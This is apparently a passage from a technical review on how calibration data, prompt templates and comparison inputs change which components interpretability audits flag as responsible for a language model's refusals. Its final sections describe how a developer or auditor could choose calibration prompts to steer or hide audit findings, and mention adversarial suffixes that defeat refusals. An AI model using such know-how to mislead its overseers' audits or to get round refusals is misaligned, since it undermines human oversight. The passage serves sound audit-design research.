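A few studies compare the lists themselves. *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) reports which half of Llama 2 7B's weights survived pruning when the calibration text was general, medical or legal. In some matrices, only 35% of the weights survived for both of the domains being compared. The maximum possible is 50%, and two random halves would share 25%. The 35% corresponds to an overlap of 0.54, compared with 0.33 by chance. Attention matrices generally had less overlap than feed-forward matrices.

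Part of any such difference would also appear between two samples of text from the same domain. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of domain from this sampling effect by pruning whole experts from mixture-of-experts models under both conditions. With the number of tokens held constant, changing the domain of the calibration text changed the set of deleted experts four to nine times as much as resampling general text did. This is the best evidence in the pruning literature that the domain changes a list far more than chance does. It may overstate the effect for single weights, because a model sends different kinds of text to different experts, which could make experts unusually specialised.

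The choice of experts greatly affected performance. When Ali and colleagues calibrated on maths text and removed half the experts from the model OLMoE, it kept 97% of its GSM8K score. When they used general text and removed only a quarter of the experts, replacing each with its average output, their models kept 92% to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but 5% to 65% of their GSM8K scores and at most 17% of their scores on code.

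### Calibration language

In *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) pruned half the weights of Llama 3 and Aya-23 models, using calibration text in Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Russian, Spanish or Swahili. They then tested the pruned models in several languages.

Calibrating in the language of the test usually gave the lowest perplexity. For Llama 3 8B under SparseGPT, perplexity on Arabic text was 17.2 with Arabic calibration and 34.4 with English. Matching the language also helped on reasoning and comprehension tasks, but less reliably. It gave the best accuracy in 26 of 50 comparisons (18 under SparseGPT and 8 under Wanda), whereas picking one of the seven languages at random would do so in about 7. Mixing languages within the same amount of calibration data often did better than using the target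 language alone, but there was no clear pattern in which mixtures worked.

Some losses did not depend on the calibration language. When Llama 3 8B had to answer factual questions in English from memory, pruning cut its score from 38.3 to between 18.0 and 20.3 with every calibration language and pruning method tested. Calibrating on more languages doesn't fix this, and the cause may be the pruning scores themselves.

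Kurz and colleagues also compared the lists of deleted weights for German, English and Chinese. For each language, they listed only the weights that SparseGPT deleted in all three runs, which reduces sampling noise. In the first layer, the lists for three of the four attention matrices overlapped by more than 0.95. The overlap was lower for the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward block, especially in early layers. This overlap peaked in the middle layers and fell again later.

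The researchers infer that early and late layers handle particular languages while middle layers do work common to all of them. If so, auditors could more safely extend findings about middle layers to other languages. But the attention output matrix also varied a lot between runs in the same language, particularly after layer 20, so part of the disagreement there is probably noise.

The language of the calibration text can matter for quantization too. He et al. stored a Llama 3 chat model's weights in 4 bits. The model solved 31.2% of maths problems when they calibrated on English web text, but 16.7% when they used Japanese text.

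### How far an audit's claim can reach

A list of components flagged using English chat prompts supports claims about those prompts, but it provides little evidence about which components produce refusals when the input is in Korean, is a long technical document or asks for code.

The effects may not be the same size for refusal. Xu and colleagues leave safety behaviour and languages other than English to future work. Refusal could rely on components that many domains share, and a change of domain would then matter less than it does for code. An auditor can test this by listing the flagged components separately for each domain, using several draws of calibration text per domain.

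Adding more domains to the calibration set makes the list of flagged components cover more kinds of text, but averaging scores over the mixture can still miss components. Suppose one component scores 8 on Korean prompts and 0 on three other kinds, while another scores 3 on all four. In an equal mixture their averages are 2 and 3, so a cut-off of 2.5 flags only the second, even though the first matters far more for refusals in Korean. The auditor would find the first by making a separate list for each domain. Averaging can also hide changes when the auditor deletes the flagged components to see whether refusals disappear. Refusals could fall in English and rise in Korean, leaving the average rate unchanged, so the auditor needs to report the rate for each domain.

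## Changing the wording and the comparison inputs

After choosing a language, a subject and a source of prompts, an auditor still has to choose how the prompts are worded. Many circuit studies build prompts from templates, which are sentences with gaps for names or nouns, so one template fixes the wording of hundreds of prompts. Most circuit methods also need a comparison input for each prompt. The choice of wording and the choice of comparison input can each change which edges an audit flags.

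### One task in many templates

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for subject-verb agreement, a task in which the model must continue a sentence with a singular or plural verb. Their templates cover 15 sentence patterns, such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", each in a singular and a plural version. They used CEAP, their own scoring method, to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, then computed the overlap between every pair of circuits.

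The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely between them. Noise can't explain this, because it would also have lowered the overlap within each group. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than tasks, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in countless ways, researchers can test only some of them, and an untested wording may use a different circuit. This warning is reasonable, but the 15 sentence templates needed only two groups of circuits, so a few more groups might cover most other wordings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the field has no principled way to predict which group a new template will join.

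They also tested whether one prompt's circuit works on another. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" has 754. They share about 164 edges, or 13% of the edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. On the second prompt, the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones was 0.12 for the full model, 0.07 for the prompt's own circuit, and −0.22 for the first prompt's circuit.

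The negative figure may only mean that the borrowed circuit did nothing, though Wu and colleagues take it to mean that the circuit pushed the model the wrong way. An irrelevant circuit would also give a negative result, because in this test every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from the comparison prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. The transfer worked fairly well in the opposite direction. The first prompt scored 0.34 with its own circuit and 0.26 with the borrowed one, so low overlap evidently doesn't always prevent a circuit from working on another prompt.

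### Sparse training as a remedy

A model with fewer connections might have to use the same ones for every wording. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text about equally well.

Wu and colleagues tested these models on two tasks in Python code: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". They compared a dense model with the sparse model closest to it in test loss, which had 3.7 million non-zero weights out of 110 million. For quotation marks, the average overlap between circuits from different templates was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. For the other task, it was 0.39 in both.

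Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of non-zero weights fell. Between 14.8 million and 0.9 million weights, it rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second. But the overlap between circuits for the two tasks rose too, so the smaller models may just have had to use the same edges for everything.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to sparse training. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of its model's edges, and a sparse model probably needs far fewer than that for such simple tasks. The rest would be low-ranked edges, which could hide good agreement among the important ones.

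### Why paraphrased datasets agree

Méloux and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. When they paraphrased the prompts and ran EAP-IG again, the average overlap between circuits was 0.799, about the same as with newly generated datasets (0.790) and well above the average with bootstrapping (0.561).

The averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. Five combinations of task and model have figures for both:

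| Task | Model | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Over the five shared combinations, the average is 0.75 for new datasets, 0.80 for paraphrases and 0.43 for the bootstrap, so the order stays the same. But the difference in the circuits' quality almost disappears. Circuits from paraphrased data disagreed with the full model on 15% of prompts and circuits from new datasets on 30%, but over these five the figures are 15% and 16%.

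These results are compatible with the two separate groups in GPT-2 small because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Suppose one wording relies on 50 edges and another on 50 different ones, and each edge scores 8 on its own wording and 0 on the other. Two single-prompt circuits for different wordings then have an overlap of 0. But in a dataset split equally between the two wordings, all 100 edges average 4. If the cut-off is below 4, every such dataset gives the same 100 edges, and the overlap is 1. The tasks also differ, since the clearest split in GPT-2 small was in subject-verb agreement, the task without paraphrases.

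Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that averaging can merge circuits in this way. They mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A circuit's faithfulness score is 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so by this test it seemed to explain both tasks well.

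Of the merged circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. An auditor who saw only the merged circuit would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms. A refusal circuit averaged over blunt commands, polite questions and role-play could be a similar mixture and still be reproducible across different samples of prompts.

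### How well a circuit carries over to another wording

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words, and used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did.

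The box task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Rai and colleagues also counted any loss larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Overlap was a poor guide to whether a circuit would carry over. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for the few that failed in both. To find out whether a list covers another wording, an auditor should therefore test it on that wording.

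Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then finding one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, because similar scores don't guarantee a shared mechanism.

Earlier work found more reuse. Researchers had explained GPT-2 small's success at IOI by a simple rule in which the model finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one left. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) added "Mary was happy" to a story in which John gives Mary a drink, so that both names appeared twice and the rule would discard both. The model still preferred the right answer, "Mary", about 89% of the time. In a harder version, "Mary" appeared three times.

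The new circuits used the same 26 attention heads as the original and kept all 110 of its edges. They added 10 edges for the first variant and 20 for the second, giving edge overlaps of 0.92 and 0.85. A fresh search for the most influential heads found the same ones, which is good evidence that the heads are reused. The edge overlaps are less convincing because the researchers built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one.

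Even so, the original circuit did not explain the model's behaviour on the new prompts. On the harder version, it favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model did (a score of 3.17 compared with 1.23). The test had replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, including the connections that register Mary's repetition, so the circuit's task was easier than the model's.

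### Heads are reused more than neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the reuse of components across prompts depends on component size. They flagged the top 10% of components separately for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in five models and six tasks. They then calculated what share of a typical prompt's flagged components were flagged for at least half of the prompts in that task. The median was 88.6% for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9% for single neurons.

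The stable lists were not specific to their tasks, however. Deleting the heads and blocks flagged for another task reduced accuracy almost as much as deleting those flagged for the task itself, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. With neurons, deleting the task's own reduced accuracy much more than deleting another task's. An auditor who wants a list that stays stable when the wording changes can flag whole heads and blocks, but may flag components that nearly every task depends on.

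A head can also appear on both lists but serve a different function in each case. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces IOI circuits one prompt at a time, recording which signal each connection carries as well as which components it joins. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clusters according to which name comes first. In Pythia-160M, they form many smaller clusters according to surface wording, such as whether the sentence begins with "While" or "Then". So an auditor can't learn from one model which kinds of rewording matter in another.

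One attention head in GPT-2 small helps copy the answer to the end of the sentence in both name orders. It received a signal for the second item in a pair when the answer was the second name, and more general signals about sentence structure when the answer was the first. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But the measured signals differed sharply between the two orders, and a list of heads alone would not have shown that difference.

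### Why the comparison input changes the question

For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one possible comparison input replaces the second "John" with "Paul", so that no name appears twice. The model processes text from left to right, so its computations on the opening clause are the same for both prompts, and an edge that contributes only there gets a score of exactly zero. Edges that carry the information that John has appeared before get high scores.

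Another comparison input replaces "Mary" with "Anna". John now appears twice in both prompts, so an edge that carries only this fact scores about zero. Edges that carry the missing name to the end of the sentence score high. The first comparison identifies edges the model uses to notice a repeated name, while the second identifies edges it uses to copy the answer. An auditor could therefore get two quite different but correct lists from the same prompt.

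This may explain part of the difference Wu and colleagues found between templates. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the comparison prompt changes the noun near the beginning, and the model has to carry that information across several words. In "The teachers the parent", it changes only the last word, and the verb comes next. Changing the template therefore also changed what the scores measured.

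Differences in the comparison inputs can't explain all the differences between templates. The IOI templates always change the name at the same point in the story, but their circuits still varied. Franco and colleagues found their clusters with a method that uses no comparison inputs.

Some researchers make the comparison input by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words. Méloux and colleagues tried nine noise levels from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, drawing new noise many times at each level. The flagged edges changed with the noise level, and the overlap between circuits varied most relative to its average when the level was near 0.2.

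A likely reason is that very weak noise tests how the model responds to tiny changes, while very strong noise destroys the sentence. At levels in between, one draw of noise may leave the answer intact while another removes it. The value 0.2 is specific to this model and this way of adding noise, but an auditor can also test a range of noise levels. Méloux and colleagues recommend doing so because a component flagged at every level is a safer finding than one flagged at a single level.

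### Two ways to pair a harmful request

These experiments cover grammar, names and simple reasoning, so they don't show how large the effects are for refusal, but the choice of pairs raises the same problem there. Suppose an auditor wants to find the components that make a model refuse "Write a guide to stealing a car", and measures how much more likely the model is to begin with a refusal than with an answer.

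The auditor could pair this request with "Write a guide to selling a car". The verb differs, so the list could include components that react to the word "stealing", components that detect a harmful request, and components that then trigger a refusal.

Alternatively, the auditor could pair the harmful request with "Write a guide to stealing a base", which is a legal move in baseball. Both requests contain "stealing", so a component that reacts only to that word scores zero. The list would instead include components that distinguish the crime from the baseball move by what is being stolen, and components that produce the refusal.

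An auditor who used the first pairing could be wrong to describe the flagged components as the ones that recognise harmful intent. Some might only detect alarming words, and would respond just as strongly to a harmless question about killing a Python process. With the second pairing, the auditor could miss those word detectors even if they cause many of the model's refusals. Running both pairings would help separate components that detect alarming words from those that recognise harmful intent, and components on both lists would be better candidates for producing the refusal itself.

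If the auditor paired the request with a paraphrase that the model also refuses, the output would barely change and the scores would contain almost no information about refusal. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates changes that alter the answer, which are suitable for finding a circuit, from changes that preserve it, which are suitable for testing a circuit afterwards.

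The two prompts in a pair must also have the same number of tokens, because EAP and EAP-IG subtract one prompt's values from the other's position by position. By default, the software that Seth and colleagues describe drops pairs whose lengths differ. In an audit of refusal, this could shift the calibration set toward short, blunt requests without the auditor noticing, because they are easier to match with harmless requests of equal length than long requests that hide their purpose.

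## When different lists explain the same behaviour

If a second set of prompts produces a different list of components, the audit's conclusion may still be right. An auditor might conclude that the flagged components matter for refusal, that they are enough to produce a refusal, or that they are the only components involved in refusal. A different list is much stronger evidence against some of these claims than others.

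### Three claims about a list

A component matters to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. An auditor can test this by deleting the component and counting how many refusals disappear. If many do, that result still holds even if a second list leaves the component out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, points out that such an effect has one correct value once the model, the inputs and the intervention are fixed. The second list does give auditors reason to doubt that every component missing from the first list is unimportant.

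A set of components is sufficient if the model still refuses when only those components work normally and the rest take their values from elsewhere, such as a comparison input. Two very different sets can both pass this test, so a changed list doesn't show that the original set was insufficient.

The claim that refusal resides only in one set of components is much easier to refute. It is false if another set, with few of the same components, also produces refusals by itself. *Dead Salmons* argues that even a large measured effect cannot establish this claim. Yet a developer who freezes the flagged weights during fine-tuning relies on nearly the same claim, because if it is false, changes to other weights could still remove the model's refusals.

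### Seven circuits for one task

Méloux and colleagues found circuits that overlapped little but disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts. They kept the Greater-Than prompts fixed and changed only the settings used to analyse Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The median of the seven circuits is identical to one of them. The last column is calculated from the circuits' sizes and overlaps.

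| Scoring method | Scores combined by | Replacement values | Edges | Error | Overlap with median circuit | Edges shared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | comparison input | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | sum | comparison input | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | median | comparison input | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | sum | average | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 28 |
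| EAP-IG, blending inputs | sum | average at each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 14 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | sum | comparison input | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
| Gradient at the two end points only | sum | comparison input | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 | 13 |

Six of the seven circuits have an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the median circuit ranges from 0.086 to 1. Some of that range is due to the circuits having different numbers of edges. The circuit with an overlap of 0.571, for example, lies entirely inside the median circuit and scores below 1 only because it has fewer edges. Size doesn't explain the whole range, though, because the 10-edge circuit shares only three of its edges with the median circuit.

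The table can't show that the model has several equally good circuits for this task, because it gives no error for an empty circuit or for random edges. On IOI, five of the seven settings gave an error of exactly 0.69, with circuits of 3 to 12 edges. Such a high and uniform error suggests that those circuits contributed very little. The 0.20 on Greater-Than might also be what almost any small circuit would get.

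### Two paths to the same answer

*Dead Salmons* uses a toy network to show that two circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so Y always equals X. If a researcher keeps A and sets B to 0, Y still equals X. The same is true if they keep B and set A to 0. Both circuits reproduce the network's output perfectly, but they have no components in common. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help to choose between them, since each has one component.

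Components A and B are redundant because the network can produce the behaviour through either one. This makes the circuit non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data from this test could single out one answer. Deleting components one at a time is no better, because the network still works through whichever of the two remains, so both get a score of zero.

Intervening on A and B separately shows which circuit is correct. If the researcher forces A to 1 when X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

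If a network's output Y is 1 only when components A and B are both 1, deleting either component breaks the network, and neither is enough alone. Similarly, two lists can have no components in common, yet deleting the components on either one can break a model's refusals, because the lists contain successive steps of one process, such as recognising a harmful request and then producing the refusal. This could partly explain why some papers place refusal in attention blocks and others place it in feed-forward blocks.

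Redundancy also occurs in trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists the possible circuits in small networks trained on XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits compute XOR perfectly, and a single circuit can have several valid interpretations.

In larger models, researchers can look for backups by removing the components they found and searching again. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) did this for refusal in models that take both images and text. In Qwen2.5-VL, successive rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 safety neurons, as later rounds exposed backups that the dominant neurons had masked. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for circuits that track whether something is alive. After the researchers removed the original circuit, EAP-IG found almost nothing in any of four models.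 A backup that needs other prompts or many more edges could still exist, but this is fair evidence that the original circuit was not one of many equivalents.

An unstable list suggests redundancy but doesn't prove it, because finite samples and approximation errors can also make circuits change, as Méloux and colleagues note. Increasing the sample size can help to tell noise from redundancy. Suppose an audit flags only the highest-scoring component. If the model has one real path and a few weaker components that score almost as high, the list may change between draws of 128 prompts but will settle as the sample grows. If two redundant components have exactly equal true averages, their order won't settle however many prompts are used.

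A list of flagged components that stays the same across calibration samples doesn't prove that only one path produces the behaviour. If component A always scores slightly higher than component B, the audit will flag A rather than B on every sample, even though B alone would produce the behaviour just as well.

### When a good average hides failures

Two circuits with the same average error may fail on different prompts, and a circuit that does well on average may fail badly on a few. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for such failures in three published circuits: the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, and a four-layer model's circuit for predicting the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

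For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 comparison inputs, giving a million pairs. Everything outside the circuit took its values from the comparison input. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Mean with original pairing |
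|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit favoured "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. But the other four involved a basketball, and one comparison input appeared in five of the ten pairs, so the choice of comparison input probably contributed too.

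Pairing every prompt with every comparison input is a harsh test. In the original IOI data, for example, both members of a pair had the same place and object. The averages were far lower with the original pairing, but the worst IOI pair was still about 15 standard deviations above the mean. The Greater-Than circuit was much more reliable, and its top answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases under the harsh pairing.

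An auditor can look for common failures with far fewer than a million pairs. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's formula, the worst result among 59 independent draws has a 95% probability of being at least as bad as the true 95th percentile. Finding rarer failures takes larger samples.

Wu and colleagues argue that another kind of extreme score is largely harmless. Faithfulness is usually the circuit's change in output between the comparison input and the original prompt, divided by the full model's change. Their score is this ratio's distance from 1, so lower is better. If the full model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 20, although the outputs differ by only 0.20. If the full model's change is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.4, the score is 0.5, but the outputs differ by 0.40.

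In GPT-2 small, researchers found a prompt that scored about 20 even when every prompt had its own circuit. Its score was 0.27 with a circuit of only 31 edges and rose to about 80 at some larger sizes. Across prompts, the worst ratios tended to occur where the full model's change was close to zero, though the absolute gaps tended to be smaller there. The researchers trace this to the most important edges, which contribute much less on such prompts, while the minor edges contribute about as much as they do on other prompts. As a result, the edges outside the circuit make up a larger share of the total.

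This convincingly explains extreme ratios but not the IOI failures, because KL divergence isn't divided by the size of the model's behaviour. In the worst IOI case, the full model also strongly preferred the right name. An auditor of refusals can avoid the problem with ratios by counting the prompts on which the model switches from refusing to complying.

Mahale warns that circuits with similar average performance can fail on different prompts. In his analyses of IOI, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracies. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.) The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so their disagreement isn't surprising. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the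 largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate and whose few failures fell largely on different prompts.

### Testing both lists on fresh prompts

When two calibration sets produce different lists of components, an auditor can find out whether the difference matters by testing both lists on prompts that were in neither set. For each list, the auditor deletes the listed components and counts the remaining refusals, then keeps only those components and counts again. The auditor should compare the results prompt by prompt, and separately for each source of prompts. Deleting only the components unique to one list shows whether they affect refusals.

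Random sets of the same size serve as the control. A flagged set that was no better than random would have only a 1 in 101 chance of beating all of 100 random sets. The random sets should come from the same layers as the flagged set and contain the same kinds of component. Otherwise, the flagged set might do better only because it is in a sensitive part of the model.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes close to this full test, but it studies copying rather than refusal. The model sees words such as A B C D, then later A B C, and must continue with D. The researchers found 75 circuits in five models, using prompts made of rarer or more common words, and tested them on held-out prompts. Average overlaps ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. Every circuit beat 100 random sets, and removing any one circuit cut accuracy to below 0.5 per cent.

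Edges listed for only one frequency band helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as they did on that band. In four of the five models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The edges shared by all bands recovered only 14% to 71% of it. An auditor who keeps only the components on every list may therefore discard many that the model needs.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They also trained small models to use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

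### Evidence for refusal

No published study appears to run this whole test on lists from several datasets of harmful prompts. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between safety regions but left how that overlap relates to actual safety for future work.

One smaller experiment shows that changing the list can change the conclusion. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) flagged 50 neurons using general harmful requests, then repeated the search with prompts about suicide. The new list overlapped with the old one by 66%, but the most important neuron on the general list was not in the new search's top 500. Deleting the 50 general neurons often made the model warn about harm without its standard refusal. On 7 of 17 suicide prompts, however, the same deletion turned an unclear answer into a refusal. An auditor who had calibrated only on general requests would probably have predicted the opposite.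 Seventeen prompts are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

Whether a circuit appears sufficient also depends on how it is tested. *CircuitKIT* reports a refusal circuit containing 256 of the 364 components in a small Qwen model. When the researchers replaced the other components' values with values from comparison inputs, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests, 1.71 times as much as random sets of equal size. When they set the other components to zero instead, the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests than to refuse them. The result comes from a single random seed, but it shows that anyone claiming a circuit is sufficient needs to state what replaced the other components.

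*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) compared two refusal circuits of equal size on 64 held-out prompts. The circuits came from different search methods rather than different prompts. The model refused 3% of the requests with one circuit removed and 6% with the other removed, so the circuits were nearly equivalent by this test. When the researchers instead kept only one circuit at a time, the refusal rates differed by 39 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 27 to 52.

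## Choosing the calibration data on purpose

Someone who knows that an audit's list of flagged components depends on the prompts could choose prompts that produce the list they want. The possible harm depends on how many prompts the person controls and how many attempts they can make, and an auditor can limit both.

### Who chooses, and what they might want

The developer often has the best calibration prompts because it holds records of real harmful requests. But it may want the audit to flag only a few components, all in a few layers, because that would support a promise to protect refusals by freezing those weights. It may also want to keep the audit from flagging a component that an overseer would ask about, such as one that reacts to the nationality a user mentions.

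An auditor has less reason to favour the model, but may hope for more work from its developer. Auditors also gain from a clear result, so one who has tried several prompt sets will be tempted to report the set that flagged the components whose deletion breaks refusals most.

A third party, such as a standards body or a university group, may have no stake in the model, but if it publishes its own dataset or scoring method, it benefits when that dataset or method appears to work. The developer can also train on a fixed public dataset before the audit.

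Choosing calibration data for its effect is often legitimate. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a method that keeps the half of a model's neurons with the highest importance scores. When the researchers replaced a mixed calibration set of 1,408 texts with 640 texts chosen for tasks that involve writing answers, a Qwen3 model retained 70% of its overall ability instead of 61%. This choice was legitimate because they wanted a better compressed model and reported what they had changed.

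The choice of calibration data can also affect a claim about safety. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to delete half the weights of two Llama chat models. They calibrated once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions. They then attacked the models with adversarial suffixes, text added to a request to get around a refusal. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 9% of the time before pruning, 13% after calibration on refusals and 24% after calibration on ordinary instructions. For Llama 3, the figures were 1%, 4% and 13%.

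Wanda only deletes weights, so these differences must come from which weights it deleted. The test requests and the safety calibration set both came from AdvBench, which probably makes the safety set look better than it is. Plain harmful requests to Llama 2 succeeded 17% of the time with either calibration set, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the difference.

### What researchers have tested

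The best evidence on deliberate selection comes from outside language models. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) examined feature attributions, which score how much each input to a model contributes to its decisions. It found that selected reference data can hide a tabular model's reliance on a sensitive feature such as gender.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether an outsider could detect cherry-picked explanations after the fact. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a decision, for example that a loan applicant would have succeeded with a higher income. Several of these explanations are usually true at once, and the same applicant might also have succeeded if she had been male. The researchers count an explanation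 as cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the provider's own criterion.

They generated explanations for 500 people in a public dataset on income, with and without a rule against mentioning sensitive features. One measure of quality is how few features an explanation changes. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted explanations did better on this measure than the unrestricted ones. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, often affected the quality measures more than the restriction did. An auditor who looked only at quality would therefore have had little chance of spotting the selection.

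Access to the code helped only if the auditor checked enough cases. In one example, the first ten cases were all consistent with the provider's stated criterion, but eight of the first 100 were not. If 8% of cases are inconsistent, a check of ten will miss them all 43% of the time. Hinns and colleagues also point out that rerunning the stated procedure shows only that it could have produced the reported explanation. The provider may have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

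No published study appears to test how much deliberately chosen calibration data can change a ranking of a language model's components. The closest evidence is about an analyst's other choices. In Mahale's analyses of a single GPT-2 small task, the two most common results were that the behaviour was in the early layers (41% of analyses) and that it was in the late layers (28%). An analyst who wanted either result could have found defensible settings that produced it.

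These statements depended far more on the evaluation metric than on the prompts, so an analyst probably has more room to steer the conclusion by choosing the metric. But Mahale used only five seeds, and someone searching for a favourable draw could try thousands.

Switching from one general text dataset to another also makes little difference for some scoring methods. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares lists of neurons calibrated on two such datasets, WikiText-2 and C4. At a cut-off of 30%, some methods gave lists that overlapped by 0.94 to 0.99, because their scores depend mostly on the weights or on activation sizes that barely differ between the two datasets. Switching from general text to refusals could change the lists much more.

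### Replacing a few prompts

Replacing a few prompts can change a component's average score by only a limited amount. Suppose each prompt gives a component a score between 0 and 1, and the audit averages the scores over n prompts. Replacing one prompt changes the average by at most 1/n, so replacing k of them changes it by at most k/n. For 5 prompts out of 128, the limit is about 0.039. If the cut-off is fixed at 0.5, a component with an average of 0.55 will stay on the list whichever five prompts are replaced.

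A cut-off such as the top 1% needs a wider margin, because it depends on the other components' scores. The new prompts could lower a flagged component's score by 0.039 and raise an unflagged one's by the same amount, so a flagged component is certain to stay flagged only if its score is more than 0.078 above the highest unflagged score. When billions of weights are ranked, many near the cut-off will have a much smaller margin.

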